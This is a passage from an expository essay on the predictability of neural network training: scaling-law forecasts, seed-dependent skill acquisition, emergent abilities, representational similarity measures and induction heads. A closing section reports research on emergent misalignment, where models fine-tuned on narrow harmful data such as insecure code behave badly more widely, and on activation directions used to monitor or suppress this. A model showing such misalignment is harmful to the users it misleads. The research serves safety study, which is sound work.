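Their largest experiment trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are the processors used for training). They fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, which gave a ceiling of 0.645. The rest of the run followed the curve closely. An ordinary power law fitted to the same results gave a ceiling of 1.0, or perfect performance. When they started the fit at 5,000 hours instead of 1,500, the power law gave a ceiling of 0.74. The forecast therefore depended heavily on choosing the right type of formula.

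This forecast also differs from the one for GPT-4, in which OpenAI used small runs to predict a separate, much larger one. Khatri and colleagues used the first half of a run to predict its second half. This is a prediction of the first kind, in the wider sense of Lorenz's term, and does not by itself show what a new run would do. The evidence about new runs comes from three independent runs of the same recipe at a smaller scale, whose fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015.

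The ceiling varied between recipes. For example, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes had no predictable ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' initial recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. They claim predictability only for stable recipes, so a forecaster has to know beforehand that a recipe will remain stable.

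*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but results in coding and planning were more variable. This is a much shorter extrapolation than the forecast of GPT-4's loss, which covered a factor of 10,000 in compute.

### When the recipe changes

A fitted law holds only while the training recipe stays the same, which limits all these forecasts. Kaplan and colleagues found smooth curves and recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. A major reason for the disagreement was that Kaplan and colleagues had lowered the learning rate on the same schedule in every run, which made shorter training look worse than it needed to be. When Hoffmann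 and colleagues tested both recommendations with equal compute, their 2.8-billion-weight model beat the 4.7-billion-weight model based on the earlier law.

Changing the data also changes the constants. For *C4*, a public collection of web text, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) constrained the two exponents to be equal and obtained a floor of 1.87 and an exponent of 0.353. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied the formula to diffusion models, which generate text differently from ordinary language models. The exponents were similar to those of ordinary language models, but the best design used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data and a correspondingly smaller model. The rate of improvement seems to carry over to new recipes better than the values do.

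A developer who has already chosen a new recipe can predict its loss by training some small models with it and fitting the curve again, which takes little compute. This works less well if the large model behaves differently from the small ones. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their trend was slightly curved, so fitting the smallest third of the models on it gave different predictions from fitting the largest third. Small runs can also show no sign of the instability that appears in larger ones, such as the loss spikes in two of van der Wal and colleagues' largest models.

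Refitting the loss curve also doesn't measure the model's other properties. To predict how often a harmful behaviour will occur, a developer must measure it in the small models and check whether it changes regularly with size. To predict how much it will vary between runs, the developer must repeat the runs at several sizes, because a law for the average doesn't describe the spread.

Outsiders can't refit a scaling law without knowing the training recipe. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size, data, training compute or training method, so nobody outside the company could have repeated its forecast. Even developers can't run this test for models that no one has designed yet, because those models have no recipe.

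## Skills that some runs acquire and others do not

Repeated runs of a recipe usually end with nearly the same loss, so a forecaster of loss can mostly ignore the seed. But the same runs can split on a particular skill, with some learning it, others not, and few in between. Such bimodal distributions are the hardest case for two of the argument's premises, that some statistics of a population are stable and that they change regularly with scale.

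In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from hundreds of seeds. One task was to count from one given number to another, such as from 5 to 9, and the other was to add two numbers, with hints for matching up the digits. The counting networks trained on examples of length 30 or less and were tested at length 60, while the addition networks trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested at 40. A network could pass only by learning a method that works beyond the lengths it had seen. An answer counted as correct only if every part was correct. At each network size, they trained 250 networks to count and 200 to add.

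At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, one that generalised well to the longer examples and one that generalised badly. Zhao and colleagues then followed single seeds from one size to the next, which is how researchers usually draw a scaling curve. On the counting task, seed 93 gave a curve with a sudden jump and seed 205 gave a nearly straight line. A seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws and its shape doesn't reflect a property of the seed.

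### How a gradual change looks sudden

Suppose failing runs score 5% on a test, successful runs score 90%, and larger networks are more likely to succeed.

| Size of network | Chance of success | Average score over all runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.3 | 30.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 0.4 | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 0.6 | 56% | 90% |

The chance of success and the average score both rise in moderate steps, while the typical run's score jumps from 5% to 90%. No run scores close to 39%.

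A researcher who trains one network of each of the three sizes has a 42% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, a 34% chance of seeing some larger network do worse than a smaller one, and a 24% chance of getting the same result from all three. Some of the jagged curves that Lourie and colleagues found in test scores could have arisen this way.

In general, if a share p of the runs succeeds, the average score is

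m = p × h + (1 − p) × l

where h is the average score of the successful runs and l that of the failures. The average can therefore rise because more runs succeed or because the successful runs get better. On the addition task, both happened gradually over most of the range of sizes. The most common accuracy jumped.

The share of runs that succeed and the accuracy of the successful runs can also move in opposite directions. When Zhao and colleagues made their four-layer counting networks wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose. The successful runs, those above 50% accuracy, improved throughout, but for a while fewer runs succeeded. Someone extrapolating from the averages at the first few widths would have wrongly predicted that accuracy would keep falling. The statistics still changed regularly with width, but the average reversed direction, which makes it harder to forecast.

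### Where the second cluster begins

The second cluster can appear abruptly. Single-layer networks of every width counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but none generalised to length 60. On the addition task, highly successful runs appeared suddenly when networks with eight attention heads per layer reached three layers, or when six-layer networks reached two heads per layer. (Attention heads are the units that determine which earlier tokens the network uses at each point.) The new cluster was clearly separate from the start. It did not form gradually from runs drifting upwards out of the failing cluster, a possibility Zhao and colleagues had considered.

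Some researchers interpret the smallest network size at which any run acquires a skill as the minimum capacity that the skill requires. Most runs at that size still fail, and success becomes the usual outcome only in larger networks. A researcher with only one run per size will therefore tend to overestimate this minimum.

This is a serious problem for the fourth premise. Once some runs succeed, the success rate usually changes gradually and a forecaster can try to extend the trend, but below the minimum size there is no trend to extend. If all 200 runs fail, the chance of success at that size is probably below 1.5%, but a forecaster can't tell from this whether it will be zero or 50% at the next size up. More runs would lower the 1.5% bound without improving the forecast.

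### The dispute over sudden gains

These experiments bear on an older debate about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes *emergent abilities* as capabilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly once size or compute passes some threshold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps are only apparent. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a model's underlying performance can improve smoothly while a score with a strict pass mark makes the improvement look sudden.

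For example, suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right with the same probability, and only a perfect answer counts. If the probability per token is 0.7, the model scores about 3%. The score rises to about 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9, and 60% at 0.95. Steady improvement on single tokens therefore looks like a sudden improvement when only whole answers are scored.

The obvious test is to replace the strict score with a continuous one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) did this for two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. It used the probability that a model gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Even so, neither measure improved much until the loss fell below a certain value. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025)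 reports that the researchers therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

Zhao and colleagues made a similar check on their addition networks. They took the loss on the worst token of each answer and averaged it over all the answers. This measure has no pass mark, yet the runs still formed two clusters, so the pass mark did not create the difference between networks that can add long numbers and those that can't.

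Their explanation partly supports both sides. Schaeffer and colleagues were right to look for something that changes smoothly behind the jumps. In these tasks, the probability of learning the skill changes smoothly, but an individual network's performance does jump. Believers in emergence were right that a network either has such a skill or lacks it, but wrong to treat the size at which one run first shows the skill as the size that makes it possible.

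It is unclear how many of the famous jumps this explains. BIG-Bench is a large collection of tests for language models. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer's group found that only 8% of the BIG-Bench tasks with the most sudden gains still showed sudden gains under better measures. The mirage argument may well be correct for the rest.

Comparisons of published models also can't settle whether the jumps are a mirage or random. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, in which no benchmark showed a sharp transition. This result is consistent with both explanations, because a mirage would leave no transition to find and averaging over thousands of models would smooth out random jumps.

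### Language models with a partly random start

Nobody can afford to train a large language model from scratch hundreds of times, so Zhao and colleagues used a substitute. They took two finished models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. Then they trained all the weights further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this *partial reinitialisation* with 80 different sets of random values for each mixture. (For the larger model, their appendix gives the number as 20.)

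When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0%. At 10% they split into two clusters, one still near 0% and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. The larger model showed the same split with fewer MMLU questions, and at 10% all its runs were already in the upper cluster.

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Models in the lower cluster scored below that because they didn't produce valid answers. The clusters therefore differ mostly in whether the models answer in the right format, and only the models well above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. Answering in the right format is a skill, since a model without it fails the exam completely, but it's a much simpler one than you would expect from the benchmark's name.

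The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the right answers instead of accuracy. For the smaller model at 10%, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). Some clusters were visible in the loss but not in accuracy, for instance among the models at 5%. By contrast, the ordinary training losses of the 80 runs formed one smooth peak, which gave no sign that the runs differed in this way.

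### How far partial reinitialisation can replace full reruns

The 80 runs shared everything the original Qwen model had learned below its last layer. Like branches of a single run, they therefore don't capture the variance between separately pretrained models, and this omission matters more if that variance is large.

On some measures, an experiment that starts from a single pretrained model misses most of the variation between runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) took versions of BERT pretrained with different seeds, trained five models on top of each to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and scored the models for gender bias. The versions' average scores had a mean of 0.45 and a spread of 0.11. If pretraining had made no difference, the spread would have been about 0.05.

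Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a similar result in an artificial setting. They fine-tuned seven models with different pretraining seeds fourteen times each. For the best and worst models, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Only models near the border between success and failure varied a lot from one fine-tuning to the next.

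Partial reinitialisation may also create variation that a normal run wouldn't have. Ordinary training never attaches a random output layer to an otherwise trained network, and this damage may partly explain the difficulty of relearning the answer format. The Qwen experiment is good evidence that runs of a real language model can fall into two clusters, and that more data or a larger model can move runs from one to the other. It doesn't give the probability that a fresh pretraining run would learn to answer MMLU questions.

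### Evidence from full reruns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in the fifty complete runs that van der Wal and colleagues had studied. In one task, the model saw a sequence, then the same sequence without its last token, and had to supply that token. All ten runs with 160 million weights succeeded, as did all ten with 410 million. At smaller sizes, only some runs ever succeeded.

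Because these runs came with many saved versions, Baherwani and colleagues could also see when each one learned the task. The times varied widely between runs of the same size, and larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next, so the jump doesn't depend on the threshold for counting the task as learned. It coincided with a change in what certain attention heads attended to. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the later attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the version from just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

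If a run acquires a skill at a random time, the success rate is the chance that it does so before training stops. Suppose a run has a 1% chance of acquiring the skill in every thousand steps. Over the 143,000 steps of these runs, its chance of success is 1 − 0.99¹⁴³, or about 76%. A larger model with a 2% chance per thousand steps would succeed about 94% of the time. This assumes a constant chance per step, but it shows how a higher chance can make learning both faster and more reliable.

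Van der Wal and colleagues had found stable average scores in the same runs, and the two results are compatible. Baherwani and colleagues noticed that models learned to solve even examples of the same task at different times, so an average over many examples smooths out the jumps. They also cite a hypothesis that loss falls smoothly because it combines the effects of a great many small skills, each learned abruptly. If the skills are independent, their total hardly varies between runs, even when each run has only an even chance of learning each skill. Similarly, Jordan's networks had nearly equal accuracy but classified individual pictures differently.

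The experiment covers only simple skills and models with fewer than a billion weights. Ten runs is also a small sample, since even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

There is little evidence from full reruns of larger models. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion weights from different seeds, and Zhao and colleagues cite it as a sign that performance on unfamiliar material can fluctuate at that size too. But ten runs could easily miss a small second cluster.

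### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Runs are especially likely to form two clusters when the training data fit more than one rule. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" One possible rule is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front. The correct English rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules produce every question in the training data, but they give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the first rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

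The training data also contained statements for the model to copy, and some of these had the nested structure that favours the correct rule. When 10% of the statements were nested, some runs scored near 0% on the sentences that distinguish the rules, and others scored between 80% and 100%. Even when all the statements were nested, some runs learned the wrong rule. At 90% nested statements, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent within each run, but they varied more between runs. Most scored 100%, and some scored 0%.

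McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had found something similar years earlier in BERT, a model trained on natural text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they fine-tuned it a hundred times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs shared the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On ordinary test sentences, all hundred scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same label in 93.1% of cases on average.

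McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer. A model that uses this shortcut will conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. In the simplest category, where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, and guessing would have given 50%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later discovery about these hundred models. Those that did relatively well on the shared-word sentences and those that used the shortcut lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape. A loss barrier between two models can therefore indicate that they have learned different things.

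The general name for this problem is *underspecification*, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examine in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. Jordan's picture classifiers are a mild case, with accuracy that is stable on photographs but less stable on sketches.

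Yang and Park provide a recent and more extreme example. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving any city's coordinates. Then they fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning data, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from the two groups. The 278 models' final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%.

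Yang and Park put 216 runs in their lowest group, 47 in a borderline group, 12 in a good group and 3 in the best. This distribution looks more like a long tail than two clusters. A forecaster who had learned to expect two clusters would be wrong here, so forecasters also need to measure the shape of the distribution.

The good runs could not be identified by their pretraining loss. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two were in the top two groups, and one or two would be expected there by chance. Models with practically the same loss can differ in whether they have an ability, which counts against defining an emergent ability by the loss at which it appears, at least for behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

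Yang and Park found differences in ordinary language models too. They trained the ten runs at each of two sizes from van der Wal and colleagues' collection on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then tested them on questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy on people who had not featured in any such questions during training ranged from 21% to 32% across the runs with 160 million weights, and from 30% to 54% across those with 410 million. The larger models were more accurate on average, and their accuracy varied more between runs.

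### Predicting the odds

When a skill is all-or-nothing, the success rate p is the statistic to forecast. An estimate of it from n runs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 80 runs and a true success rate of one half, the standard error of the estimated rate is 5.6 percentage points. That is small enough to tell a rare skill from a common one, but following a trend takes more runs. In the invented example, 80 runs at each size would not be enough to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 30% to 40%, because the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 7.5 points.

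Most experiments have far fewer runs. Three of the eight language models in *Through the Looking Glass* failed, which is compatible with any failure rate between about 9% and 76%. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) found that small models trained to imitate a larger one either succeeded or collapsed depending on the seed. With three to six runs per setting, it could show that collapse happens but not how often.

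A developer can't tell from the success rate whether the next run will acquire the skill. If the rate is 60%, the best forecast for a single run is a 60% chance of success, and someone who always predicts success will be wrong four times in ten. Looking for lucky seeds doesn't solve this. Yang and Park found that luck depended on the combination of starting weights and data order. When they paired the starting weights of ten runs with one another's data orders, a run's original score predicted neither how its starting weights would do with other data orders nor how its data order would do with other starting weights.

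After pretraining, a developer can do somewhat better by examining the model itself. Yang and Park applied a simple probe to each model before fine-tuning. The top tenth of the probe's ranking included 7 of the 15 models that later did well, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but missed the other 8. Once training is complete, the developer can test for the skill directly, if someone has thought of the right test. The ordinary test sentences, for example, did not distinguish between McCoy and colleagues' hundred models.

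## Whether separately trained networks learn the same internal representations

McCoy and colleagues' hundred models behaved similarly on ordinary test sentences but differently on others, so researchers may have to look inside two models to know whether they are alike. If runs that end at different weights still develop the same internal structure, a finding about one model also holds for the others that the same recipe could produce. Researchers who located the mechanism behind a harmful behavior in one run would then know what to look for in the next.

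The evidence so far is mixed. Van der Wal and colleagues found the same linguistic information in every normal run they studied with probes. But Kwok and colleagues found that the representations of disturbed networks differed more when the loss barriers between the networks were higher. Whether two networks count as similar also depends heavily on how researchers compare them.

### Matching neurons

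Comparing the weights directly doesn't work, because two networks can have the same neurons in a different order. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) instead compared what the neurons respond to. They trained four networks on ImageNet from different starting weights, and all four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. They correlated the activity of every neuron in one network with that of every neuron in the same layer of another to find the best matches.

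Among the 96 neurons in the first layer, the best-matched had correlations near 1 and the worst-matched about 0.3. Some features therefore appear in both networks, and others seem to belong to only one. The average correlation was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer remained when neurons were matched by mutual information, a more general measure of dependence.

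The second network may have the same information even if its neurons match poorly with those in the first. Suppose one network has two neurons with independent activities x and y of equal variance, and another has neurons with activities (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. No neuron in one has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other, yet each pair can be calculated exactly from the other pair. Li and colleagues found signs of this in small groups of neurons, which covered the same range of patterns in different networks even though the individual neurons differed. One-to-one matching also has a problem if one network uses six neurons for faces and another uses five, because the sixth has to be paired with an almost unrelated neuron.

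Researchers can also match learned features. They fit a *dictionary* to each network, which is a long list of directions in the space of a layer's activity, chosen so that adding up a few entries approximately reproduces the activity on any input. Then they look for entries that point the same way in both networks. This works even when features are spread over several neurons, but fitting a dictionary is itself a training run with random starting values, and the same activity can be built from different entries. For example, activity of (1, 1) can be one entry, or the sum of the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two dictionaries may therefore differ even if the networks do not, so a fair test would also compare two dictionaries fitted to the same network.

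### Comparing whole layers

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, does not pair anything. For each network, researchers make a table K of how similar its activity is for every pair of inputs, after subtracting the average activity. Then

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖)

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two pairs of neurons in the example with x and y give the same table, so their CKA is 1.

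*Neighbour overlap* is a simpler measure. For each input, it finds the k other inputs whose representations are closest in each network, then calculates the fraction of these k inputs that the two networks have in common. It averages this fraction over all inputs.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose two networks encode six pictures with a single neuron each:

| Picture | Activity in network A | Activity in network B |
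|---|---|---|
| First cat | 0 | 0 |
| Second cat | 1 | 1 |
| First lorry | 10 | 20 |
| Second lorry | 11 | 21 |
| First teapot | 20 | 10 |
| Second teapot | 21 | 11 |

With one neuron, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. The correlation here is 0.50, so CKA is only 0.25. But every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so neighbour overlap with k = 1 is 100%. The two measures differ because the networks group the same pictures together but arrange the groups differently.

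CKA can also be high when two networks disagree about which pictures are most alike. Suppose one network places pictures of four cats at 0, 1, 3 and 4 on a line, and pictures of four lorries at 100, 101, 103 and 104. A second network swaps the positions of the two middle cats, and likewise of the two middle lorries. Every picture then has a different nearest neighbour in the second network, but CKA is still 0.999 because the large distance between cats and lorries dominates the table of similarities.

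Unrelated networks also score above zero by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA's chance level is much higher than neighbour overlap's and rises with the width of the network. With 1,024 test inputs, neighbour overlap with k = 10 has a chance level of 10/1,023, or about 1%. For two layers whose activity is spread evenly over 256 dimensions, the chance level of CKA is 256/1,023, or about 25%. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which favours deep models because they have more layers that could match by chance.

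Shared architecture also produces similarity that has nothing to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two models have learned the same thing, unless it is clearly higher than the score for untrained models of the same design.

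### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in architecture and training data or work with different material, such as pictures and text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For their main evidence, they gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, and found that neighbour overlap between the two kinds of model increased with the language model's ability.

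This claim covers a wide range of recipes, and its tests typically use one published model per recipe. If models with such different recipes converge, runs of a single recipe presumably do too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with a correction for chance. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures, then shuffled the captions many times and recalculated the scores. This gives a threshold τ that unrelated models would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

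(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. They applied the same correction to the best score over all pairs of layers, so the advantage of deep models should also disappear.

Before the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues found no systematic rise in CKA with model size. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours are. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

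Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arguing that taking the best score over all layers can distort it. The layers with the most effective dimensions have the highest chance level, and they can set the threshold even if the best real match is in another layer. If that threshold rises faster with model size than the real similarity does, the correction can turn a rise into a fall. In the LLaMA family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, in the middle of the models or at the end, the correction didn't change the trend's sign. They conclude that convergence of the whole arrangement remains an open question.

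Neighbour overlap also has a problem with scale. Shi and colleagues discuss *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study, which found that the overlap between vision and language models collapsed on much larger sets of inputs. Ten neighbours out of a thousand are the nearest 1%, whereas ten out of a million are the nearest 0.001%, so the larger test requires agreement on much finer distinctions. Overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs. The models seem to agree that a picture of a dog belongs near other dogs, but they agree much less about which dogs are closest.

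A third proposal is that models share relations across the whole set of inputs without sharing distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes this distinction. Part of its evidence is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, found separately for each model. Larger models share more of these links. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so most of this evidence repeats what neighbour overlap already showed.

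Part of the dispute is about what "the same" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that no one can assess the Platonic hypothesis without specifying this. If two representations count as the same whenever some linear formula converts one into the other, convergence can become trivial, because a layer with more neurons than there are test inputs can usually be converted into any other representation of those inputs. Representations from models of different widths and designs will generally not count as the same if all distances have to match exactly.

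Two networks can even produce identical outputs and have a low CKA. Suppose a layer carries two uncorrelated features of equal variance, and the next layer needs both. One run doubles the first feature and another doubles the second. In each run the next layer halves the doubled feature, so the outputs match. Each table K is then a sum of two parts, weighted 4 and 1 in one run and 1 and 4 in the other, so CKA is (4 × 1 + 1 × 4)/(4² + 1²), or about 0.47.

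Shi and colleagues proved that something similar happens in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them. Without weight decay, and with extremely small steps, training preserves each run's initial imbalance, as in the network with two weights. Independent runs therefore almost never have a CKA of exactly 1, however much data they train on. With weight decay, the best solutions for a given set of data all have the same distances between inputs. This suggests that the recipe can determine whether runs converge on the same distances, although several of the theory's predictions failed in ordinary networks.

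### When induction heads appear

Similarity scores compare whole layers, but researchers can also look for one known mechanism in many models. The best-known example is the *induction head*, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B. For example, after "Anna Petrova" has appeared once, such a head can help the model predict "Petrova" after the next "Anna", even if the name was not in the training data.

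To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much a head attends to the token that followed it in the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1. The score stays low early in training and then rises abruptly.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when this happens:

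U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of training steps before the rise, B is the batch size (sequences per step), and C is the context length (tokens per sequence). For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context length reduces the number of steps by about 35%, and doubling the batch size reduces it by about 23%. Both changes increase the number of tokens needed, because each step uses twice as many tokens and the number of steps falls by less than half.

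The formula was fitted to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size and context length, which are known and included in both the predicted and observed numbers. In five harder tests, the formula was fitted to 80% of the models and used to predict the number of steps for the rest, and its predictions accounted for between 77% and 93% of the variance.

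Aoyama and colleagues also trained six of the combinations of batch size and context length with three seeds each. Their published values appear to be base-10 logarithms of the number of steps. If so, the standard deviation between seeds was about 2% to 16% of the number of steps, while the averages for the combinations ranged from about 800 to 20,000 steps. Even with only three seeds each, the number of steps clearly depended far more on the combination than on the seed.

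This is good evidence for the fourth premise, because an abrupt change inside the model occurs at a time that depends regularly on the recipe. In Baherwani and colleagues' results, by contrast, runs of the same size learned simple tasks at widely varying times. The difference may arise because repeated pairs of tokens are so common in text that learning to copy them brings a large benefit early in every run, whereas other skills bring a smaller or rarer benefit.

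Whether induction heads form depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text, controlling how often a token reappeared and how often it was then followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were reappearances, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20%. A forecaster could be confident that the next model trained on ordinary text will have induction heads, but less confident after a large change in the data.

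The measurement takes the best score among all the heads in a model, so it shows that every run develops a head of this kind, but not that it is the same head each time. Researchers who find it in one run must search for it again in the next. Aoyama and colleagues also leave open whether models that form induction heads at different times end up working similarly.

### Different solutions to one task

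A training recipe can also allow more than one solution. For example, in addition on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. One network could memorise all 144 answers. Another could turn each hour into an angle, add the angles and read off the result. If the training data contain every possible sum, the two networks give the same answers. If the data contain only half the sums, the second network can still solve the rest, but the first may have to guess.

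Networks that use the same method can look different too. Suppose one network places the hours around a circle in steps of 30°, as on a clock, and another places them in steps of 150°. Both can add angles and recover the right hour. But the neighbours of 12 are 11 and 1 in the first network and 5 and 7 in the second. No hour has the same two neighbours in both, and the CKA between the two representations is exactly zero. Someone who compared only the representations would conclude that the networks have nothing in common, although they use the same method.

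In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that because of this kind of underspecification, ordinary testing can't establish that a widely used system is safe. They still think the structures networks learn may reflect real properties of the world, which would make separately trained networks more likely to learn the same ones. But they cite a 2023 study by Chughtai and colleagues as a reason for doubt.

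The small language models that learned different rules for forming questions are a real example. A researcher who examined only one of them could describe its rule correctly and still be wrong about most of the others.

### Directions linked to misaligned behaviour

Researchers have also looked for shared structure behind harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning a language model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Researchers find a direction linked to this effect by taking the average difference in internal activity between misaligned and normal answers. Removing the component of activity along this direction can reduce the bad behaviour.

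In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had nearly the same direction. They measured this by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Most of their values were above 0.8. If this holds generally, developers could find the direction once and use it to monitor or correct other models.

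*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of datasets. In a 32-billion-weight Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In a Qwen model, changing only the format of the medical advice, by rewriting it as computer code, gave a direction whose similarity to the original was only 0.46.

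They also tried using one model's direction to correct another. The Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the supposedly universal direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%, more than three times the original rate.

The two Olmo models started from the same pretrained model, which should have made it easier for a direction to transfer. But this experiment varied the training data, not the seed, so two runs on the same dataset might still share a direction. The high similarity among the advice datasets makes that plausible. The harmful intervention was also a single case, but it is enough to show that developers can't assume a direction will transfer to a model with different training data.

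The rule for predicting where the bad behaviour would appear transferred across the datasets better than the direction itself. Before any fine-tuning, Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far the original model's representation of each test question was from its average representation of the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that average drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset.

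### What carries over from one model to its siblings

If runs converge, researchers can apply results from one model to others, but how much they can apply depends on what has converged. If the runs share neighbourhoods, a sibling will probably group ordinary inputs in much the same way. A mechanism found in every run tested, like the induction head, is probably present in the next run too, though perhaps in a different place in the network. Using a particular neuron or direction from one model to change another requires much closer agreement, and the result with the insecure-code direction is a good reason to test the change on the second model before relying on it.

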